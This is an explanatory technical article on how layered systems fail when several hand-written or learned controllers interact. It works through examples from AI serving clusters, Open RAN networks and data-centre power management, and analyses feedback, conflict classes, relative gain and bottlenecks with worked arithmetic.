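# How Systems Fail When Learned Agents Control Several Interacting Layers

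## Layers, control loops and learned agents

Engineers build most large technical systems in layers. A layer is a part of a system that makes its own decisions from its own measurements, and that serves other parts or relies on them. In a mobile network, one layer sets the strength of a transmission and another picks the route the data will take. In a data centre, one layer assigns work to machines and another keeps the machines' power use within the available supply. For decades people wrote the rules for these decisions by hand. Machine learning now produces more and more of them, sometimes in several layers of the same system. This makes an old engineering problem worse, because the whole system can slow down, swing back and forth or stop working even when every layer does its own job well.

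A company might run a public chatbot using a large language model on a pool of machines, with four controllers managing the pool. A controller is anything that repeatedly measures a system and changes a setting in response.

| Controller | What it measures | What it sets | Local objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission controller | Requests waiting, answers running late | Which requests may enter | Few accepted requests that miss their deadline |
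| Router | Queue and memory use on each machine | The machine that gets each request | A short wait for the first word |
| Autoscaler | Load across the whole pool | The number of running machines | Enough machines and no more |
| Power controller | Electricity drawn | Processor speed | Consumption below the limit |

A local objective is the quantity that one controller is trained or told to improve. The operator instead cares about the system objective, which here is useful answers on time, at a tolerable cost and within the building's power limit. No row of the table contains this objective. The controllers are also coupled, meaning that one controller's action affects what another measures or can achieve. For example, when the power controller slows the processors, answers take longer, and the router and the autoscaler receive measurements that show the delay but not its cause.

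Real services have the same parts. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (Sisodia, 2026) describes llm-d, open-source control software that sits above the programs that run the model on each machine. It holds incoming requests in a central queue, admits them by priority and fairness, and then picks a machine for each. *RTP-LLM* (2026), by engineers at Alibaba, treats admission limits as part of reliability because spare machines alone will not absorb every surge. For the power limit, *PowerGrad* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hierarchy of controllers that divides scarce electricity among the machines of an AI cluster.

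### Control loops, hand-written and learned

Each of the four controllers runs a control loop, a cycle of measuring, deciding, acting and measuring the result. *No “Power” Struggles* (Raghavendra, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from data centres. A controller aims to keep a processor 75% busy. It measures 10%, compares that with the target, and lowers the processor's clock speed step by step. The same work now takes up more of the processor's time, so the reading rises towards 75%, and power consumption falls. The effect of an action on the next measurement is called feedback.

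Much depends on how strongly the controller reacts and how old its information is. The gain is the size of the correction for a given error; the delay is the time before the effect of an action shows up in the measurements. Take the autoscaler, and let e(t) be the number of machines it has at step t minus the number it needs. If it corrects a fraction g of the error at every step, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t) = (1 − g)·e(t).

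Suppose the service needs 100 machines and has 60. With a gain of 0.5, the pool grows to 80, 90, 95 and so on. With a gain of 1.5, it overshoots to 120, drops to 90, rises to 105, and still settles. With a gain above 2, each overshoot is larger than the one before.

Now let each reading be one step old, perhaps because the monitoring software averages over the last few minutes. The rule becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t−1).

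A gain of 1 corrected the whole error in one step when readings were fresh. With old readings, it makes the number of machines cycle endlessly through 60, 100, 140, 140, 100 and 60. The autoscaler orders 40 machines, then orders 40 more because its reading still shows the old shortage. The loop now settles only if the gain is below 1, half the previous limit, and it avoids overshoot only if the gain is 0.25 or less. The time a new machine takes to load the model has the same effect as an old reading, unless the autoscaler counts machines already on order.

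In a hand-written controller, somebody chose g. A learned agent is a controller whose decision rule came out of training, either on recorded data or by trial and error. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error kind. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the decision rule, called a policy, so as to raise the expected sum

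r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …,

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A router trained this way would observe the queues, choose a machine, and receive a reward that falls with every second the user waits. It would have to try some machines that look poor, since it cannot otherwise find out whether they are. Electricity appears nowhere in that reward, so training gives it no weight.

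Many learned controllers are simpler. The router that Mitra, Braun and colleagues built at Google for llm-d, described in *Predicted-Latency Based Scheduling for LLMs* (2026), combines a learned prediction with a hand-written rule for choosing a machine. A regression model estimates how long a request would take on each machine from the prompt's length, the queue, the memory in use and how much of the prompt the machine has already processed for earlier requests. The router then favours the machine with the shortest predicted time or, if the request has a deadline, the one predicted to meet it with the least time to spare. It also borrows a technique from trial-and-error learning. On 1% of requests, it ignores its preference for machines that already hold the prompt, so that other machines build up stored results too. This router's objective is also local. *Toward Sustainable Distributed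 LLM Inference* (2026) suggests feeding it power readings as a future experiment.

### Why engineers build in layers

When wireless researchers were proposing many schemes in which layers would tune themselves to each other, Kawadia and Kumar (2005) argued in *A Cautionary Perspective on Cross Layer Design* for keeping layers separate. Although layers can disturb one another, separating them lets people design each part alone. A programmer can write software without knowing which processor will run it, and a chip maker can design the processor without knowing the software, so long as both respect the agreed boundary. Claude Shannon proved that, under his assumptions, engineers can design data compression and error protection for communication separately and lose almost nothing, which is why one network card can carry any kind of data. Kawadia and Kumar credit the Internet's success mainly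 to its layers and only secondarily to its algorithms, but they admit that this is open to dispute.

A designer can work on one part alone only while the other parts behave like a fixed service. Once layers adapt to one another, the designer has to consider how each choice affects the whole system, including parts that seem unrelated. Adaptation also creates feedback loops that run through several layers, and a loop can oscillate even when every piece of it is sensible. Kawadia and Kumar advise drawing a graph with a node for every setting and an arrow for every dependency. Each closed loop whose parts act at similar speeds then needs its own proof of stability. In their simulations of hand-written protocols, a reasonable adaptation in one layer lowered the network's throughput.

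They concede that breaking the boundaries is tempting. They cite a proof that, in wireless networks where signals fade quickly enough with distance, no scheme can beat the layered design by more than a constant factor. But a constant-factor improvement can still matter a great deal, and the proof covers radio, not AI services. An AI service's router benefits greatly from knowing details that belong to the layer below, especially which machine has already processed the start of a prompt. As Sisodia notes, even a perfectly efficient machine repeats work already done elsewhere if the router sends it a request that belonged on another machine.

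Learning also weakens the boundary between layers, because an agent's training data contain the effects of whatever the other layers were doing at the time. The agent therefore adapts to those layers' behavior even if the graph has no arrow for that dependence.

### Where learned agents act

AI serving has the clearest case of a learned controller in everyday use. Google runs the latency-predicting router in clusters of Vertex AI, its commercial AI platform, where Mitra and colleagues report cuts of up to 40% in the wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) and in the gaps between later ones. Google Cloud's *Use predicted latency-based routing with GKE Inference Gateway* describes how customers can use the same method. In a benchmark modelled on a week of traffic to a Google service, the median time for a complete answer was 9.06 seconds with the learned router, 13.42 seconds with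 hand-set weights engineers had tuned for that traffic, and 15.98 seconds with plain rotation among machines. The published headline gain of 43% matches the comparison with rotation, while the gain over the tuned weights is about a third. In a different test, where stored prompts kept displacing one another from memory, the learned router did no better than hand-set weights.

The same predictor can also act at the admission layer. llm-d's *Latency Predictor* documentation describes an optional component that rejects low-priority requests when, by the model's estimate, no machine can meet their deadline. One learned model can thus steer two of the four controllers in the running example. *A Predictive and Synergistic Two-Layer Scheduling Framework for LLM Serving* (2025) describes NexusSched, a research system in which a model that learns during operation guides both the choice of machine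 and, one layer down, the order of work inside each machine.

Autoscaling has credible alternatives to learning. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes a controller built on a queueing formula with three parameters. On a cluster of H100 processors, this controller missed a latency target in 7 of 127 control cycles, while a controller based on measured throughput missed it in 27 of 128 but ran fewer machines on average.

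Mobile networks are moving in the same direction through Open RAN, a radio network design with open interfaces that can run control applications from several vendors. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes its two control platforms. One runs applications called rApps, which handle slow optimisation and policy. The other runs xApps, which adjust radio settings in near real time. *Enabling Real-Time AI in O-RAN* (Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues, 2026) puts the xApps' control loops at 10 milliseconds to 1 second.

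The slow platform is ahead in deployment. AT&T (2025) announced the first rApp from an outside vendor to optimise an operator's live network. Verizon and Ericsson report AI-based rApps that run around the clock in the field without human intervention, with gains of up to 8.9% in download throughput, and Verizon plans to install the controller nationwide. Such deployments are still uncommon. An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in TelecomTV's *Vivo Brazil puts Ericsson’s Agentic rApp as a Service to the test*, said that only a few of the many rApp suppliers have shown them at production level. xApps had a slower start. Omdia's *Unleash the 5G power*, an older survey of vendors, attributed this to immature specifications and to equipment makers who preferred to keep fast control inside their own products. Ericsson (2026) and T-Mobile are now running large commercial trials of learning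 inside such products, on live traffic. A neural network predicts radio conditions for the scheduler, the component that decides which user transmits when. They report up to 15% more download throughput than with the older hand-written method. Since Verizon and T-Mobile are different operators, these reports do not establish that any one network yet has learned agents in both its slow and fast layers.

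Networks controlled by agents at every layer have so far only been proposed. *Agent-Native Wireless Communications* (Liu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents built on language models at four layers, from the application down to the radio signal, with another language model to translate the operator's wishes into goals for each layer. Its example covers a single radio cell, where one agent picks the group of users to serve and another shapes the antenna beams. Agents making both decisions together used the spectrum better than an agent at either layer alone. *Networked AI* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes large populations of agents that learn continually, with a separate layer above them meant to keep the whole system stable.

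### What learning changes

An engineer can read a hand-written autoscaler's code, find its gain and calculate that it will oscillate when its readings are one step old, but cannot do the same by reading a trained model. Belter and Głąbowski point out that the usual methods for detecting conflicts between controllers start from predefined rules or known dependencies, and that a learned model may expose neither. Operators need a fallback for when they cannot tell why the system is behaving as it is. The Alibaba engineers recommend keeping a way to redirect traffic by hand, and llm-d switches to a hand-written score if its predictor stops responding.

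A learned rule is also specific to the conditions it was trained in. The llm-d predictor assumes that all machines in a pool have the same processor type, model and settings, because its inputs describe how busy a machine is but not what kind it is. Llumnix, another serving system, has a predictor that learns from past processing times. Llumnix's *Predictor-Enhanced Scheduling* documentation warns that any change to the service that alters those times "invalidates the fitted model", and the old samples stay until someone restarts the scheduler. In the running example, an autoscaler that adds a new type of machine could make the router's predictions inaccurate in the same way, even though neither has a fault.

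Hand-written rules also become outdated. Google's learned router outperformed weights that had been carefully tuned for the same traffic, and those weights would need retuning when the traffic changed. The need for retuning is a large and fair part of the case for learning, but with hand-written rules an engineer can see which weight is out of date.

Retraining replaces stale rules. Google's predictor retrains continuously on recent requests and sorts its samples by operating conditions, so that a busy week does not erase what it learned in a quiet one. Analysys Mason's *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (2026), which draws on a survey of 50 large operators, finds that the need for real-time updates to AI models is pushing rApps towards subscription software that the vendor keeps current. But retraining also changes the agent that neighbouring layers interact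 with. If an engineer tested the autoscaler with last month's router and the router has since been retrained, that combination no longer runs.

### Correctness, stability and efficiency

Raghavendra and colleagues judged their hand-written data-centre controllers by three tests that apply to any layered system. One of them, correctness, means that the system respects its limits, such as a power budget or a promised response time. They allow short violations of a thermal power budget, provided the controller bounds their length, because a machine takes time to overheat. A power limit set by a fuse leaves less room for violations.

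A system is stable if it settles after a disturbance, without oscillations that grow or persist. Efficiency is how much of the system objective the operator achieves within the limits, compared with the best the same equipment could achieve. Since that best is usually unknown, the comparison can instead be with the best alternative anyone has tried.

A system can pass one test and fail another. An admission controller that rejects every request keeps power consumption low and never oscillates, but it makes the service useless. The autoscaler that swings between 60 and 140 machines fails the stability test even though its swings never grow. Over a full cycle it averages 100 machines, the number the service needs, so an operator who checked only the daily average would miss the problem.

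## How one layer's decision disturbs another

The data-centre study by Raghavendra and colleagues looked at five hand-written power controllers that operators could already buy in 2008. The workloads ran in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, several of which can share one physical server.

| Controller | Purpose | What it changes | Time between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
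| Efficiency controller | Match a server's speed to its work | Processor clock speed | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Server manager | Keep one server within its power budget | Processor clock speed | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Enclosure manager | Keep a chassis of servers within its budget | Clock speeds in the chassis | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Group manager | Keep a rack or a whole data centre within its budget | Clock speeds in the group | Seconds to minutes |
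| Virtual-machine controller | Save power by packing work onto few servers | Location of virtual machines; idle servers switched off | Minutes to hours |

An operator would have good reason to want all five, but without coordination they disturb one another through several channels. The same channels exist in radio networks and AI services.

### Two controllers, one setting

The efficiency controller and the server manager both set the clock speed. Suppose a busy server exceeds its power budget and the server manager slows it down. The same work now keeps the processor busy 95% of the time. The efficiency controller, which aims for 75%, responds by raising the clock speed, and the server goes back over budget. In the study's simulations, the efficiency controller acted at every step, while the server manager, which is responsible for safety, acted only at every fifth. The two controllers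 also ran, uncoordinated, on one real server in the lab. Under sustained high load, the server went into thermal failover, the emergency response to overheating.

The O-RAN Software Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) describes two xApps, or radio network control applications, that make opposing decisions about the same user. One moves the user out of a crowded cell, while the other tries to move the user back because too many transfers between the two cells are failing. The user then bounces between the cells.

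### Different settings, one measurement

Controllers can also interfere when each adjusts a different setting. 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards, calls it a "metric-value conflict" when control loops change different settings but target different values of the same measurement. In the AI service from the previous section, the autoscaler and the power controller both affect how long users wait.

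Even controllers that want the same value can cause trouble, because each corrects the whole error as if it were alone. The autoscaler with readings one step old settled only if its gain was below 1. Take two controllers that each correct 0.6 of the same error from equally old readings. Either one settles when it runs alone. Together they follow

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2·e(t−1),

and the swings grow. Two teams could each test a controller properly and still produce this result.

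Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, describes a 17-machine web service with two hand-written policies that both responded to delay. One switched servers on and off, and the other changed processor speeds. Running them together increased energy consumption. *Integrating Adaptive Components* (2007) reports that choosing jointly which servers to run and at what processor speeds cut energy use by more than half when the load was not high, while keeping delays acceptable.

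Sometimes the goals themselves are incompatible. A 3GPP draft describes a hypothetical case in which one loop tries to keep a machine's load above 90%, to make full use of the machine, and another tries to keep it below 90%, to avoid congestion. The operator has to change one of the goals, because better timing or measurements would not resolve the conflict.

### One resource, several users

The virtual-machine controller and the group manager control different things but depend on the same supply of electricity. To save power, the virtual-machine controller may pack so much work onto a group of servers that they exceed the group's power budget. The group manager then has to slow the servers, and the work performs worse.

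Coupling through a shared resource can stay hidden until the resource runs short. Suppose two AI clusters share a supply of 1,000 kilowatts and each has its own limit of 600. At an ordinary load of 450 kilowatts each, neither affects the other, so a test would find no coupling. But if each draws 550, they overload the supply even though each is within its limit.

The scarce resource can also be a controller. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) defines a "policy conflict" in which several slow-layer policies rely on the same xApp. The xApp could carry out any one of these policies by itself, but it cannot satisfy them all in the current state of the network.

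### An action mistaken for a fact

A controller's measurements include the effects of other controllers' actions, usually unlabeled. In the 2008 study, this causes the virtual-machine controller to make two opposite errors. One server type in the study had clock speeds from 533 MHz to 1 GHz, and arithmetic with these two speeds shows how each error arises.

In the first example, a server's work needs 40% of its full-speed capacity. The efficiency controller slows the server to 533 MHz, where the same work keeps the processor 75% busy. The virtual-machine controller then treats the server as three-quarters full and sends it no more work, although 60% of its full-speed capacity is free.

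Suppose a server's work needs 90% of its full-speed capacity, but the server manager slows it to 533 MHz to stay within the power budget. The processor is always busy, yet it completes only 53% of what it could at full speed. A controller that measures load by completed work treats almost half the server as free and sends more. The reading stays at 53% however much work arrives, so the controller can keep adding work. Raghavendra and colleagues call this a vicious cycle. Failures of this kind that outlast their cause need more than a misreading to start, but they commonly begin with one.

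Kawadia and Kumar found a similar error in how two hand-written radio protocols interacted. The lower layer sent data faster over short links, where the signal is strong, at 11 megabits per second up to 99 metres but only 2 beyond about 200 metres. The routing layer above chose the path with the fewest links. It found neighbours through messages always sent at the slowest rate, which carries furthest, so it counted long, slow links the same as short, fast ones. With 18 radios in a line, average throughput was 226 kilobits per second. When they turned rate adaptation off and allowed only the fastest rate, long links no longer existed, so routing had to use short ones and throughput rose to 455. In a random layout of 50 radios, the total rose from 349 to 583. Kawadia and Kumar suggest that a different routing measure might have solved the problem, and do not blame the rate adaptation.

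Better information would prevent many such errors, but it is often unavailable. *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance* (Kansal, Liu and colleagues, 2009) points out that much software runs on platforms its developers don't control, next to workloads they know nothing about.

### Setting the target instead of the knob

Raghavendra and colleagues' remedy leaves the clock speed to the efficiency controller alone. The server manager changes the efficiency controller's target instead:

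new target = old target + β·(measured power − power budget),

where β is the server manager's gain and the target never falls below 75%. If the server draws too much power, the target might rise to 90%. The efficiency controller then slows the processor to make it busier, as it would for any other target, and power falls. The two controllers no longer undo each other's work.

The upper layers follow the same principle. The group manager gives budgets to the enclosures and servers, and the enclosure manager gives budgets to its servers. Each recipient obeys the lower of its own budget and the one it receives. The virtual-machine controller needs more changes. It converts each reading into the load the server would have at full speed, which corrects the first of its two errors. The conversion cannot account for work that a slowed server never completed, so the controller also receives the power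 budgets and reports of violations, and it packs virtual machines less tightly when violations occur.

The paper sketches a stability proof for the lowest two layers. If raising the target by one unit lowers power by c, then each step the server manager takes multiplies its error by (1 − βc). This is the autoscaler's equation from the previous section with βc as the gain, so βc must also stay below 2 for the error to shrink. The proof requires the server manager to act slowly enough that the efficiency controller settles between steps.

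To test the design, the researchers simulated 180 servers using 180 records of real server load from nine companies' sites. The table compares each arrangement with a baseline that has no power management. "Blade A" is a low-power server and "Server B" is a larger one.

| Arrangement | Power saved | Performance lost | Server budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade A, coordinated | 64% | 3% | 5% |
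| Blade A, uncoordinated | 72% | 12% | 8% |
| Blade A, uncoordinated, "min Pstates" | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Blade A, coordinated, packing ignores budgets | 76% | 8% | 23% |
| Blade A, coordinated, packing uses raw readings | 56% | 2% | 3% |
| Server B, coordinated | 57% | 6% | 7% |
| Server B, uncoordinated | 63% | 19% | 1% |

The uncoordinated controllers saved more power but lost three to four times as much performance. Coordination reduced budget violations on Blade A but increased them on Server B, although the paper describes its benefits as consistent. The case for coordination is stronger when power is scarce. When server budgets were set 20% below each server's maximum instead of 10%, and higher-level limits were also tightened, the uncoordinated controllers on Blade A had a server budget violation rate of 28%, by whatever measure the simulation used, compared with 2% for the coordinated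 ones.

The "min Pstates" variant appears to resolve conflicting clock-speed requests from the controllers by choosing the lowest. This removed every violation on Blade A but did not change the performance loss. Conflict over the shared clock speed therefore seems to explain the violations, while most of the performance loss had another cause, probably packing too much work onto slowed servers.

These are simulations based on simple linear models of power and performance. The researchers say the results understate the danger, because their uncoordinated controllers interact somewhat randomly and the recorded loads are mostly low.

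### The Open RAN conflict classes

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, sorts conflicts between xApps into direct, indirect and implicit.

In a direct conflict, two xApps request different values for the same setting. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives an example in which one xApp requests 1 decibel more transmission power to help users with a weak signal, and another requests 1 decibel less to save energy. The requests cancel out, so the power doesn't change. If the required minimum signal is −95 dBm (values closer to zero mean a stronger signal), this does no harm in a cell where the weakest user receives −90 dBm, but in a cell where the weakest user receives −102 dBm, the energy-saving xApp has blocked a needed increase in power.

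In an indirect conflict, xApps control different settings that affect the same performance measure. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, give the example of an xApp that tilts an antenna to improve coverage. The tilt raises the rate of dropped calls. Another xApp is responsible for keeping that rate low but does not control the tilt.

An implicit conflict arises from an interaction that nobody had mapped. In the same paper, a load-balancing xApp pushes users out of a crowded cell into its neighbours. At the same time, an energy-saving xApp with no information about this move lowers the neighbours' transmission power. The users arrive in cells with a poor signal, and more of their transfers fail.

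Researchers have complained for years that the boundary between the last two classes is unclear. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, call the Alliance's definitions incomplete and say that some papers label indirect conflicts as implicit, which in their view undermines those papers' methods. They regard an implicit conflict as a "vague form of indirect conflict". Their own detector shows why. When a performance measure falls below its threshold, the detector looks up which setting has just changed:

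1. If the xApp responsible for the measure made the change itself, there is no conflict.
2. If another xApp made the change and both control that setting, the conflict is direct.
3. If the operator's records list the setting as one that affects the measure, the conflict is indirect.
4. In all remaining cases, the conflict is implicit.

Under this procedure, an event's class depends on what the operator knows. Once someone adds the missing link to the records, the same event counts as indirect next time. A coincidence could also end up in the last class, for instance if traffic surged just as an xApp changed an unrelated setting.

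Other definitions depend on the system itself. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a conflict implicit if one setting alters another. For example, changing a cell's bandwidth changes how many blocks of spectrum another xApp can distribute. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when each xApp respects its own limits but together they break a hidden limit of the whole system, as the two clusters did with their power supply.

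The conflict between the load balancer and the energy saver would therefore be classified differently from paper to paper. It is implicit under Wadud and colleagues' definition because the link was missing from the records. It looks indirect under Sharma and colleagues' definition, since neither setting alters the other and both affect the users' signal. Its class under Fang and colleagues' definition would depend on whether the two xApps broke some system-wide limit. These differences matter because several groups now train classifiers on labelled conflicts, and their accuracy figures are comparable only if the labels mean the same thing.

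All three classes describe conflicts between applications at the same level. *COMIX* (2025) calls these conflicts horizontal and uses "vertical" for conflicts between levels, such as when an xApp contradicts an rApp's policy. The conflict between the server manager and the efficiency controller would be direct in Open RAN's terms. But the virtual-machine controller's conflicts with the layers below it are vertical, and the three-way scheme has no separate category for them.

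### Drawing the dependencies

The dependency graph that Kawadia and Kumar recommend is more useful with a plus or minus sign on every arrow. Abdelzaher uses a plus when a rise in the first quantity raises the second, and a minus when it lowers the second. The product of the signs around a closed loop shows whether the loop reinforces a change (positive) or counteracts it (negative).

Abdelzaher's example is a web server with two hand-written policies. When the server has little to do, an energy policy slows its processor. Delay rises, and the admission policy, which treats delay as a sign of overload, accepts fewer requests. The server now has even less to do, so the energy policy slows it again. Although each policy alone forms a negative feedback loop, together they form a positive one that reduces throughput.

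The same method works for the AI service. In the table below, "load" is the share of time the processors are busy. The router is omitted to keep the graph small.

| When this rises | This changes | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Number of machines | + | Autoscaler |
| Number of machines | Load | − | Work spreads over more machines |
| Number of machines | Electricity drawn | + | Every machine uses power |
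| Electricity drawn | Processor speed | − | Power controller |
| Processor speed | Electricity drawn | + | Faster processors use more power |
| Processor speed | Load | − | Work finishes sooner |
| Load | Delay | + | Requests queue for longer |
| Delay | Requests admitted | − | Admission controller |
| Requests admitted | Load | + | More work arrives |

The autoscaler's own loop, from load to machines and back, is negative, as are the loops of the power controller and the admission controller. But the loop from machines to electricity to speed to load and back to machines is positive, because two of its links are negative. More machines draw more electricity, the power controller slows all the processors, load rises, and the autoscaler adds still more machines. Neither the autoscaler team nor the power controller team would find this loop by studying only its own controller.

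Drawing such a graph for a real network is much harder. Wadud and colleagues' paper on AI-powered conflict management estimates that a modern cell has more than 2,000 adjustable settings, and that 20 xApps sharing only five of them would give about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval. Many arrows in the graph are also unknown. Santos's *O RAN Forensics Data Driven Reconstruction of Conflicts with Graph Neural Networks* models hand-written and learned xApps with the same kind of graph, and says the challenge is constructing it.

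One way to find the missing arrows is to infer them from data. Sharma and colleagues simulated one base station and one user, and randomly varied the bandwidth, spectrum blocks, transmission power and number of antennas. They trained a model to predict performance from these settings, and used SHAP, a method that measures how much each input contributes to a prediction, to see which settings mattered. From this they drew a graph and estimated how much changing each setting affects performance, on average and in particular network states.

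The causal step is necessary because correlations in a running system can suggest the wrong cause. An autoscaler adds machines when delays are long, so its logs show high machine counts alongside long delays, and a naive model could predict that adding machines increases delay. Making changes at random avoids this problem, but few operators would allow that on a live network.

When different vendors built the controllers, there may be no data from running them together. Fang and colleagues therefore start from recordings of each xApp running alone. They train models of the xApps and the network, then search for starting conditions and user movements under which the models predict that the xApps will perform badly together. The search penalizes situations where the models' predictions are uncertain, because it would otherwise find model errors instead of conflicts. In simulation, the method's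 rank correlation was about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect, compared with at most 0.34 for the alternatives. That is good enough to decide what to test first, but too weak to certify that a combination is safe.

### Measuring the strength of coupling

Engineers in process industries have long used the relative gain to measure the strength of a loop, which the loop's sign does not indicate. Edgar Bristol introduced this measure in 1966. It compares a setting's effect when the other controller is off with its effect when that controller is on.

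Let u₁ be a percentage change in the number of machines and u₂ a percentage change in processor speed. Let y₁ be the resulting change in the service's total capacity and y₂ the change in electricity drawn. Suppose that

y₁ = 1·u₁ + 0.8·u₂

y₂ = 0.8·u₁ + 1·u₂.

With the power controller off, speed stays constant and 10% more machines give 10% more capacity. Now switch the power controller on, and let it hold electricity constant, so that y₂ = 0. The second equation then gives u₂ = −0.8·u₁, and putting this into the first gives

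y₁ = u₁ − 0.64·u₁ = 0.36·u₁.

The same 10% more machines now add only 3.6% to capacity. The relative gain is the first effect divided by the second, 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. A value of 1 means that the other controller makes no difference to the final effect, and a large value means that it cancels most of it. For any two loops with own gains k₁₁ and k₂₂ and cross gains k₁₂ and k₂₁, the formula is

relative gain = 1 / (1 − k₁₂·k₂₁ / (k₁₁·k₂₂)).

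The relative gain array lists this number for every pairing of a setting with a measurement. Here it is

| | Number of machines | Processor speed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2.78 | −1.78 |
| Electricity | −1.78 | 2.78 |

A negative entry means that the setting's effect reverses direction once the other loop is closed, so pairing machines with electricity and speed with capacity would be a mistake.

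Even the natural pairing can have a negative relative gain. Suppose 100 machines each use 300 watts when idle and another 700 at full speed, in a building limited to 100 kilowatts, which is just enough to run them all at full speed. The autoscaler detects a shortage and adds 20 machines. Each machine's share of the power falls to 833 watts, which leaves 533 for computing, so the processors run at 76% of full speed and the 120 machines together do the work of 91. Adding 1% more machines at the same speed raises both capacity and electricity use by 1%, while running the same machines 1% faster raises capacity by 1% but electricity use by only 0.7%. The relative gain is therefore 1/(1 − 1/0.7), or −2.33, which means that the positive loop in the graph is stronger than the autoscaler's own negative loop.

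The outcome depends on the hardware. If the extra 700 watts grew with the cube of processor speed, slower processors would be much more energy-efficient. The same 20 machines would then raise capacity to about 110, and the relative gain would be 1.9. The dependency graph is the same in both cases, so someone has to measure the gains.

The relative gain can miss an interaction that runs in only one direction. It depends on the product of the two cross gains, so it equals 1 whenever either of them is zero. If new machines drew a great deal of electricity but processor speed had no effect on capacity, the measure would show no interaction, although every change the autoscaler made would still disturb the power controller. The gains also hold only for small changes around one operating point. Below the building's power limit, for example, the power controller does nothing and the autoscaler has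 its full effect.

Even careful tuning of an autoscaler can go wrong if it is done while a power limit is in force. Suppose an engineer finds the autoscaler sluggish because each new machine achieves only 0.36 of what it should, and sets the gain to 1.39 to get an effective gain of 0.5. If the limit is later raised, or a cool night leaves power to spare, the effective gain rises to 1.39, which is too high for readings that are one step old.

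The relative gain describes only the steady state, so the figure of 0.36 applies only after the power controller has finished responding. Until then, the autoscaler's action has its full effect, and the autoscaler may base its next decision on a reading that is about to change. The calculation also assumes that the power controller holds electricity use exactly at the limit, which a learned controller may not do.

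## Bottlenecks from optimising each layer alone

A system can perform badly even when no controller cancels or misreads another's actions. It can be correct, stable and within every limit, yet deliver much less than the same equipment could. Operators may not notice, because each layer's own figures look good. In the simpler case, a layer improves a part that was not limiting the system's performance. In the harder case, the layers have settled on settings that they can improve only by changing them together.

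### More capacity in the wrong place

Suppose an AI service answers each request in three stages. A search engine finds documents, a language model writes an answer from them, and a filter checks the answer. The stages can handle 100, 60 and 80 requests a second, and 200 arrive. The service's output is

min(200, 100, 60, 80) = 60 requests a second.

The language model is the bottleneck, meaning that its capacity limits the output of the whole system. But the longest queue forms in front of the search engine, so an operator who upgraded the stage with the longest queue would upgrade the wrong one. The table shows how many requests each queue gains per second.

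| | Queue for search | Queue for model | Queue for filter | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original service | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Search capacity doubled to 200 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 60 |
| Model capacity doubled to 120 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Doubling the search engine's capacity improves everything its own team measures. The search engine completes twice as many searches and its queue stops growing, but users wait just as long. A request that arrives one minute into the rush waits 140 seconds either way. Before the upgrade, it spends 60 seconds in the queue for search and 80 in the queue for the model. Afterwards, it spends all 140 in the model's queue. The upgrade may even make the service worse, because the service now has to store search results for many more waiting requests, and those searches are wasted if the users give up.

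Doubling the model's capacity raises output only to 80, because the filter becomes the new bottleneck. How much improving one stage raises output depends on the capacity of the other stages, which that stage's own controller usually does not measure.

A learned agent rewarded for every completed search would make the useless upgrade by itself. The operator could reward it only for answers that reach users, but then the reward stays at 60 whether the agent runs 60 searches a second or 200, so the agent has little to learn from. Adding a small penalty for each search makes 60 searches a second the best choice.

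### A better combination that neither layer can reach

Now take two layers with two settings each, and a task whose run time in seconds depends on both.

| | Lower layer: old setting | Lower layer: new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Upper layer: old setting | 10 | 12 |
| Upper layer: new setting | 13 | 6 |

The system starts with both layers on their old settings, and the task takes 10 seconds. Changing only the upper layer raises this to 13 seconds, and changing only the lower layer raises it to 12. Changing both would reduce it to 6, but each layer keeps its old setting because changing alone makes the task slower. Better local objectives would not help, because both layers are already optimised to shorten the same run time.

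Ordinary trial and error doesn't lead the layers to adopt their new settings together either. If the lower layer uses its new setting a fraction p of the time, the upper layer measures an average of 10 + 2p seconds with its old setting and 13 − 7p with its new one, so the new one looks better only if p is above 1/3. Similarly, the lower layer benefits from its new setting only if the upper layer uses its own more than 2/9 of the time. If each agent experiments on 1% of its trials, they try their new settings together only once in 10,000 trials. The upper agent then measures an average of 12.93 seconds with the new setting and 10.02 with the old, and correctly concludes that switching alone would make the system slower.

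The starting point and the order of moves matter too. Suppose the lower layer starts on its new setting and the task takes 12 seconds. If the upper layer moves first, it also switches, and the task takes 6 seconds. If the lower layer moves first, it goes back to its old setting, and the task gets stuck at 10 seconds.

Testing every combination would avoid this problem, and this example has only four. But ten layers with ten settings each have 10 billion combinations, whereas testing each layer by itself takes 100 trials.

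### Fast links and slow routes

Kawadia and Kumar's radio simulation has a similar structure. Turning off the hand-written rate adaptation roughly doubled throughput on the line of 18 radios, because routing could no longer choose long, slow links.

The adaptation made sense by the link layer's own standard, because it ran every link about as fast as its signal allowed. Before sending data, a radio transmitted a short request at the slowest rate. The receiver measured the signal strength and replied with the fastest rate the link could support. A good link could also send up to five packets in one turn, while the weakest sent one.

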